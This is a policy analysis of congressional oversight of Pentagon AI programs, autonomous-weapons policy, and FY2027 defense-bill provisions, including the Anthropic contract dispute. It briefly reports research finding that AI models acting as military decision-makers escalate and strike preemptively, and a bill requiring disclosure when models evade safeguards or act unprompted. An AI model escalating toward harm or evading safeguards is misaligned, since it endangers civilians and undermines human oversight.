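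Pentagon officials testify at posture hearings. The House Armed Services Committee published transcripts of the 2023 and 2024 hearings as *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024) and *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025). The newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025) summarized the 2025 hearing, and the transcription company Rev published an unofficial transcript of the 2026 hearing as *Military Innovation Hearing*.

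| Hearing | Head of CDAO | Other witnesses | Figures on CDAO's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2023 | Craig Martell | Chief Information Officer | $36.8 million received to bring AI into combatant commands; $225.5 million requested for joint command and control |
| March 22, 2024 | Craig Martell | Chief Information Officer; head of the Defense Information Systems Agency | 65 contracts with nontraditional companies and 75 with small businesses |
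| May 8, 2025 | Douglas Matty | Acting Chief Information Officer | None in the newsletter's summary |
| May 14, 2026 | Cameron Stanley | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; head of DIU | 13,000 targets struck in 38 days with the help of CDAO's software; 1.4 million users of its chatbot platform |

In 2023 Gallagher asked Martell, who had led machine learning at Lyft, for metrics the subcommittee could use to judge him the next time he appeared. Martell suggested measuring how quickly a new tool came into use and how much commanders relied on data to make decisions. He admitted that he did not yet know how to measure all of this.

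A year later Gallagher opened by saying that the policies Congress had passed "seem to have made little progress". He asked Martell, who was about to leave, which metrics he would use to judge his own tenure. "Massive increase in demand for getting it right," Martell answered. Demand had not been among his measures in 2023, and it doesn't show whether people have what they want. With seven seconds left, Gallagher raised poor results in surveys of CDAO's staff.

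The five-minute rule explains some of this, but members also failed to follow up on written answers. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that the Pentagon downloaded data from many F-35 missions and then threw it out because it had nowhere to store it. He asked when this would stop, and Martell promised a written answer. That answer was "I defer to the CDO of the F–35 program, USAF", meaning the aircraft program's chief data officer. Moulton's formal written question got the same reply. Nimitz Tech's summary of the following year's hearing does not mention the subject.

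Martell also explained that a model learns from past data, so one trained in peacetime will get worse as a war changes the data it receives. The Pentagon tended to deliver a model and just keep trusting it. He said that monitoring models after delivery would be his "biggest charge" to his successor, Radha Plumb. The problem deserved a second hearing. By May 2026 US forces had used AI heavily in a real war, but no member asked how well the models had held up.

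### Command systems and the cloud

Members followed Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) more consistently than any other program. JADC2 is a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services so that, for example, an Air Force sensor could guide a Navy missile. Gallagher complained in 2023 that each service was building its own version. He asked whether Martell had studied why two predecessors, the Global Information Grid and the Joint Information Environment, had failed. Martell said he had "tried very hard to ignore history" because he did not want to absorb old habits.

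Martell also promised the first version of a data layer, software that lets different systems find and share data, by the end of May 2023. He told the 2024 hearing that CDAO had built a "minimum viable capability", mostly with the companies Palantir and Anduril, and was testing it in exercises every 90 days. He appears to have broadly kept the promise, though no one asked whether the first version had arrived on time.

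Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, then asked what would happen if CDAO could give orders to the services. RAND had criticized CDAO's predecessor for lacking that power, but Martell did not want it. He thought headquarters would impose solutions that did not fit, and that it needed authority only over how data moved into and out of each service.

In 2025 Matty told Bacon, by then the chairman, that the program was on a successful path. Stanley (2026) gave a rather different account. He wrote in his prepared testimony, *Written Statement for the Record*, that the Department would consider centralizing the work as it turned Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven, into a permanent program. Members did not ask what would happen to the data layer.

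Subcommittee members pressed harder on cloud computing at least once. The Pentagon had planned to buy it from a single company under the JEDI contract, but canceled that plan in 2021. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Gallagher said the Pentagon had lost two and a half years, and John Sherman, its Chief Information Officer, agreed that it should have moved faster. In 2024 Sherman reported 47 orders under the new contract and more than 50 in preparation. He gave no value for them, so the count doesn't show how much computing offices had moved to the cloud under the contract.

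### Stanley's numbers

By the time Stanley testified in May 2026, the Pentagon had moved CDAO and DIU under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Chief Information Officer had testified at a separate hearing. Khanna noted that all three witnesses were making their first public appearance before the panel.

Stanley said that Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He told members that work which once took days now took seconds. He made the same claim in his written statement, but also wrote that the time needed to coordinate targeting fell "from weeks to hours". The two claims may describe different steps. The difference matters because people may still have hours to check a target that software finds in seconds.

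Other figures also differed. Stanley said CDAO could award contracts in as little as six days, according to Rev's transcript, but his written statement gives 45 days for agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. He wrote that GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, had 1.2 million users and 60,000 AI agents, while Michael said 1.4 million and 100,000. Rapid growth could explain that difference. Stanley also wrote that just over 30,000 people had received training on the platform, about one in 40 of its users. Members did not ask about any of these discrepancies.

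No member cited a GAO report at the 2024 or 2026 posture hearings, although GAO's audit would have given them better questions. GAO estimated in 2023 that CDAO oversaw close to 700 AI projects. Stanley described seven new ones but did not say what had happened to the rest. The contracting times he gave address the complaint that the Pentagon buys too slowly, but they do not show whether it now has the buying guidance that GAO found missing.

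Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who is not on the subcommittee, was the only lawmaker to ask about civilian harm. She asked whether CDAO considers the risk to civilians when it chooses AI tools for targeting. Stanley first said that other offices were responsible, then that his staff looked at the risk "every day". He argued that people and AI make fewer mistakes together than either does alone. That may be true, but he gave no error rates. Bacon closed the hearing after her questions because members had to vote.

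### DIU and Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely through the Defense Innovation Unit. The Pentagon put the cost at about $1 billion and kept many details secret, including some of the systems it chose. After the August 2025 deadline, the press reported that deliveries numbered in the hundreds.

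Members learned very little about Replicator in the public part of the 2024 posture hearing. Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked whether the Pentagon was doing enough on uncrewed aircraft. Martell said that CDAO was building a "sandbox" for Replicator, where companies could test their software on military data. Fallon followed up on CDAO's tools but did not ask how many systems the Pentagon had ordered or what they cost. The public session ended after 56 minutes and members moved to a classified one, where they may have learned more. Secrecy can protect a military advantage, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether members asked about orders and costs in the classified session.

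Nobody mentioned Replicator at the 2026 hearing, even after Owen West, who had been running DIU for seven weeks, said that a year earlier the Department "didn't have a weaponized drone program". A year before the hearing, Replicator had been running for almost two years and was three months from its deadline. West may have meant a program for small, cheap attack drones.

West was there to promote Drone Dominance, effectively Replicator's successor. Under this program the Pentagon commits $1.1 billion in advance, and companies compete for it in flying trials judged by military operators. The advance commitment makes it easier for startups to raise capital and plan production. The first trial involved more than 300 flights, and 23 of the 25 finalists were new to defense work. Members can check Drone Dominance more easily than they could Replicator, because they know the sum committed and can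 ask next year how many drones it bought.

Many of the questions to West concerned local interests. Members from New York and Virginia put their areas forward for a DIU regional hub, and a Minnesota member invited West to visit the hub in that state. Jeff Crank of Colorado asked about secure facilities in Colorado Springs, then pressed Michael on why DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had ended DRACO, a nuclear rocket project. Michael said that the project had served its purpose and that NASA would take over the work. Eugene Vindman, the Virginia member, quoted General David Petraeus's complaint that the military was buying drones without a doctrine for using them. West agreed that the military needed a doctrine and said that work on one was under way.

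### The charge of industry influence

Critics can point first to the witness list, since two of the three witnesses in July 2023 worked for companies that sell AI. One of those companies, Scale AI, had secured $250 million in Pentagon funding, according to C4ISRNET. Wang's five-point plan for the country called for more AI spending, labeled data, testing, new projects and workforce training. In the same statement, he said Scale already labeled data for the government, was building a platform to evaluate AI models, and had worked with the Pentagon on training. Gallagher acknowledged that the Pentagon was Wang's customer, but nobody asked how much the plan would benefit Scale. Gallagher also entered into the record an essay by Wang and another by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in defense companies.

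Gallagher's later job at Palantir adds to the suspicion. In March 2024, a month before Gallagher left Congress, Martell named Palantir first among the companies that CDAO could not have done without. But Gallagher had been calling for faster adoption of commercial technology since his first hearing as chairman, so the job is weak evidence that he changed his position for an employer. Campaign donations are also hard to interpret, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

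In the panel's defense, its members need technical help and say so. Gallagher asked the July witnesses not to assume that he understood them, and Slotkin described Congress as "the flip-phone generation". People who build AI systems can explain them, but so can others. Martell, who had worked in industry and by then had nothing to sell, gave the subcommittee its most useful warning about the industry in 2024, when he said that companies pitched AI "as magic" and that the idea of models reasoning in place of people was "way-overhyped". The subcommittee could have heard more testimony like this by seating an auditor or an independent tester beside each vendor.

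Members can also question officials directly about conflicts of interest, as Khanna did in 2026 when he asked Michael about his stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract. Michael said he had sold the shares for about five times their earlier value. He testified that the previous head of CDAO had signed the contract before Michael oversaw that office, and that he had stayed out of all xAI matters while he held the stock. Khanna said he was satisfied. Michael's testimony is a clear statement that others can check, although Khanna did not ask for the recusal document.

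Defenders also argue that new companies make the Pentagon less dependent on its old contractors, and some evidence supports this. Michael reported five fixed-price contracts for cheap munitions with new entrants, under which the companies, not the taxpayer, bear most of the risk of cost overruns. Gaetz worried in 2024 that Lockheed Martin could use its control of F-35 data to keep competitors out. Martell proposed separating the data from the applications that use it, so that the Pentagon could replace one supplier's software without losing access to the data.

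The Pentagon could also become dependent on newer contractors. Palantir supplies Maven Smart System, which according to Stanley has more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the president. No member asked Stanley whether the Pentagon could move its data to a competitor's product. If it cannot, it will depend on Palantir much as it depends on Lockheed Martin for the F-35.

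## Autonomous weapons policy and the 2027 defense bill

The subcommittee's May 2026 draft of the FY2027 defense bill would require the Secretary of Defense to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Other sections would speed up the delivery of new AI models and create a system for reporting their failures.

### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It classifies weapons by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that follows the aircraft a pilot chose is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that circles an area and attacks whichever radar it finds is autonomous. So is a ship's gun that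 fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor stands ready to stop it, though the directive calls this kind of weapon operator-supervised. One of the 2026 Senate bills uses nearly the same definition.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reads the directive as allowing a person to study the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate by itself. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, cites her reading.

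Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must agree before formal development begins. For the second review, before the military fields the weapon, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Emil Michael, who holds the research and engineering post, also oversees the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit, so he may have to judge weapons that his organizations helped to develop. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

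The 2023 revision kept the standard of human judgment. It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and created a working group to support the reviews.

### Three duties to tell Congress

Congress has so far left the content of the policy to the Pentagon and asked only for information about it. The FY2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, including the reasons for the change. The FY2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, including those that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the FY2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, and must describe the weapon, the rationale and how long officials expect the waiver to last.

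All three duties apply after the decision, so a Secretary could delete the standard of human judgment and explain the decision a month later. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that officials can extend a waiver beyond its original period without telling Congress, and suggest that Congress close this gap.

### Section 1513 and the rewrite

The subcommittee's proposals are in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The full committee's leaders, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, released this print on May 26, 2026. The subcommittees did not hold their own markups in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), so the subcommittee's members never voted on the text as a panel.

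Section 1513 would give the Secretary one year to revise the directive and any related policies. The new policy would have to include:

1. criteria for sorting systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences;
2. requirements for approval, validation, oversight and permitted use in each category;
3. requirements for operator intervention, override and resilience;
4. requirements for auditability, traceability and accountability;
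5. procedures for rapidly fielding a system after a material change to its software, model, data or operating context;
6. safeguards and notifications for systems with temporary or conditional approval;
7. testing and training in proportion to the risk;
8. a timetable for reviewing approved systems again.

The section bans nothing, sets no fixed level of human control, and does not contain the phrase "human judgment". The new policy must be consistent with existing Department policy, but the Secretary can change that too. Several requirements are worded to favor the user in combat. Rules on overrides, for example, must be "realistic and combat-effective". The summary at the front of the print refers to "rapid revalidation" of systems, whereas the fifth element in the bill text calls for "rapidly fielding" them after a change. Revalidation means checking a system again, but a Secretary could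 field a changed system quickly with very little checking.

The section's most important change would be to extend policy to AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, including software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. The directive's definitions cover weapons, so a program that proposes targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, however much the officer relies on it. Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the Iran campaign, would almost certainly come under the new policy.

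Congress would also get more information than it does now, because the Secretary would have to report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses officials had approved, restricted or suspended.

President Trump ordered his own rewrite of the directive on June 5, the day after the House committee approved its bill. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to finish it and required a review of the policy every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. If it did, section 1513 would require officials to check the new version against the eight elements and perhaps revise it again.

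Sections 1512 and 1513 of the FY2026 act, which is already law, concern AI security. The U.S. Congress' *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's FY2027 bill, uses the same numbers for sections on nuclear missiles, so the sections are easy to confuse.

### Sections 1512 and 1501

Section 1512 of the print would have the CDAO create a framework for putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms, with the goal of doing so within 30 days of their public release. There would be no penalty for missing that goal. The framework would include security tests, a registry of model versions and a faster authorization process that reuses earlier paperwork. It would also have to follow existing testing rules and the AI security provisions of the FY2026 act. The CDAO would report every year on progress toward the 30-day goal, but the only metrics the section requires are measures of time, so the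 reports would not have to show whether the models worked.

Section 1501 would create a Department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its definition of an incident includes cases where a system causes unintended harm, goes outside approved limits or performs much worse in realistic conditions. It also includes near misses, in which a system's behavior could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Aviation safety programs also collect reports of near misses, because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes.

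Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report problems. The Department could not punish someone who reported in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". That wording would let a supervisor cite a second reason, but it is still useful protection for a contractor's engineer who finds a fault in the company's own product. Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective actions.

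### A targeting aid under the three sections

Suppose a military staff uses a program on a shared AI platform to search drone video and propose targets, which an officer accepts or rejects. On March 1, the company that makes the underlying model releases a new version. Under section 1512, the CDAO would aim to have it on the platform by March 31, after security tests and a shortened authorization. If the Pentagon had built the program for a single mission, outside the shared platforms, section 1512 would not apply.

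The directive's senior review does not apply to this program today, because the officer selects every target. Section 1513 would bring the program under policy, and the new model would count as a material change. The consequences would depend on rules the Secretary has yet to write. He could require staff to run both versions on recent video from the same region and compare their errors. He could also decide that the security tests were enough, although a secure model may still fail to recognize trucks reliably.

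In April the new version starts to label water tankers as missile launchers, and an officer notices before anyone fires. This is a near miss under section 1501, so the Department must ensure that it is promptly reported to a designated official. That official decides whether the problem needs a Department-wide, program-level or local response. A Department-wide problem requires a written correction plan, and staff must confirm that they have made any fixes in the plan before they continue using the system. For a program-level problem, the Secretary coordinates whatever response he considers appropriate, so staff might keep using the faulty version in the meantime. The section requires no particular response to a local problem.

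The official's choice of category therefore matters more than anything else in the section. Even if the officer had missed the error and the strike had killed the drivers, Congress might see the case only as part of a yearly total. The twice-yearly reports under section 1513 would show whether the Pentagon had restricted or suspended the program.

### Agentic AI in the report language

Two instructions in the print's report language concern agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. One calls for an evaluation, by March 1, 2027, of Project Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit program that uses AI agents in military planning. The combatant commands would have to assess the program's effect on the speed and quality of plans. The evaluation report must also include a proposal to expand the program across the joint force,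 which presumes a favorable result.

The other calls for a briefing from the CDAO by March 31, 2027 on at least five uses of agents in military functions, which may include "fires", the military's term for attacks with weapons. The requested topics include security, cost and barriers to rapid adoption, but not how often the agents make mistakes.

Another instruction calls for a strategy on AI that can work where an enemy has cut communications. Such AI would be militarily useful because jamming is common in modern war. But section 1513's rules on operator intervention are harder to apply in those conditions, since an operator cannot override a drone that no longer receives signals. The print does not explain how the Pentagon should reconcile the strategy with those rules.

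### Speed or firmer limits

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, made the strongest official case for speed in his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, which states that "speed wins". Defense officials argue that US forces must make decisions faster than their opponents, and a long approval process can leave troops with an old model while an enemy uses a newer one. Delay also reduces safety when the update fixes a dangerous fault.

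Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, both Democrats, want firmer limits in law. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to put most of their June 8 bill into the committee's own defense bill. The resulting text, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), is much more specific than the subcommittee's print.

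| Subject | Subcommittee print | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Rules on intervention and override, at a level the Secretary chooses | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way to intervene or stop the system |
| Senior review | The Secretary sets approval rules for each category | Puts the directive's existing review into law |
| Testing | In proportion to risk | The Pentagon's operational testing office must check performance against enemies who adapt |
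| Records | "Appropriate" auditability | Data and logic behind target selection |
| Errors | Incident program that includes near misses | Repository that includes near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No provision | Bans AI from the decision to launch or detonate |

The Senate committee's text directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It keeps the undefined word "appropriate" but adds functions that every system must have. It relies on a testing office whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the text leaves unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the reviews.

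The Senate approach protects safeguards better because only Congress could remove them from a statute, while the House approach would let the Secretary weaken the policy at any time. The main weakness of the Senate approach is that detailed rules about AI may soon be out of date but would stay in force until Congress changed them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, forcing Congress to revisit it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

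Research on planning tools gives another reason for caution. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports findings that AI models acting as military decision-makers tend toward rapid escalation and preemptive strikes when time is short. An officer's power to stop a weapon would not correct that bias if the officer had already accepted the plan. Section 1513 does cover such planning tools but leaves the safeguards to the Secretary.

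### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had contract terms that barred the military from using its AI in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its limits, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive actions against it that Liang calls unprecedented. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The dispute with Anthropic was still unresolved in October.

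The phrase "any lawful use" makes the defense bill more important. The directive is only a policy, so if companies cannot set their own limits, Congress is the main body outside the executive branch that can make a use of AI unlawful. The Senate text would make it unlawful to use AI for nuclear launch decisions or in weapons that lack the required controls. The subcommittee's three AI sections would create no such prohibition and do not address whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its model.

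Most of the legislative response came from senators. Democrats Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly introduced or sponsored bills on military AI around June. Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and the Senate committee's text includes substantial parts of their bill. The committee left out a provision in Gillibrand's bill that would have banned AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

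In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks of Indiana, a former ranking member of the subcommittee, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and training, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or taken unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days of finding it material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

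The sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for the bill. Banks stressed theft and insider threats, while Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill would complement section 1501 because the Pentagon sees how a model fails in use, while the company that made it may learn the cause first. In the targeting aid example, the company might have known about the fault before the officer did. The bill would not settle the argument with Anthropic, because it would require companies to disclose risks but would not limit how the military may use their models.

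### From the committee to the negotiations

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill 44 to 12 on June 4, 2026. JED (2026), an electronic warfare trade journal, still listed sections 1512 and 1513 under the numbers they had in the print. Members had also proposed requests for reports in the subcommittee's area, including one from Ronny Jackson of Texas on plans for a national security AI institute, according to the committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*.

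Basumallik and colleagues quote a requirement in the House text of section 1513 to "preserve existing human command responsibility", with procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. The subcommittee's print lacked this requirement, so the full committee probably added it at its markup. In the example, it would help investigators establish who approved a strike on the tankers, but it would not set a minimum time for that person to check the target.

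House Armed Services Committee Democrats praised the bill as bipartisan in their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, but that support did not last. The House rejected the first terms for debate on June 30, by 198 to 224, and narrowly accepted new ones on July 21. The next day it passed the bill by 216 to 212. According to Lee's (2026) *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, Smith attributed his party's opposition to the war in Iran, arguing that any support for defense was "de facto supporting this war". The vote therefore shows little about what members thought of the AI sections. The House used the committee's text as its base and allowed votes on 320 amendments, so the bill it passed kept the language on command responsibility unless one of those amendments removed it.

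The Senate committee had approved its own bill, S. 4784, by 18 to 9 on June 10. On July 14 a motion to end debate on taking up the bill failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60. Democrats again objected to the war. Republican leaders tried another motion on July 27, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). On September 18 POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct, wrote in *POGO's FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* that the chambers were about to start negotiating and that the Senate could use its committee's bill even if the full Senate hadn't passed one.

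The House bill also faces an unrelated obstacle. Under the July 21 terms, House leaders attached the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, to the bill. Trump has said he will sign no other legislation until Congress sends him that measure, but Senate Republican leaders have said they lack the votes for it.

As of early December 2026, the two chambers have not published a compromise. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the subcommittee prints and the House bill but no negotiated text, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, from November, still treats S. 4784 as the authorization bill. Trump signed the previous act on December 18, so the timing is not unusual. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass a final version before the new Congress convenes on January 3.

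The Pentagon is reorganizing without waiting for the act. Section 917 of the Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set dates for the next steps in a memo. The memo came from the leaders of Project Agincourt. Owen West, who heads the project, had testified before the subcommittee in May as head of the Defense Innovation Unit.
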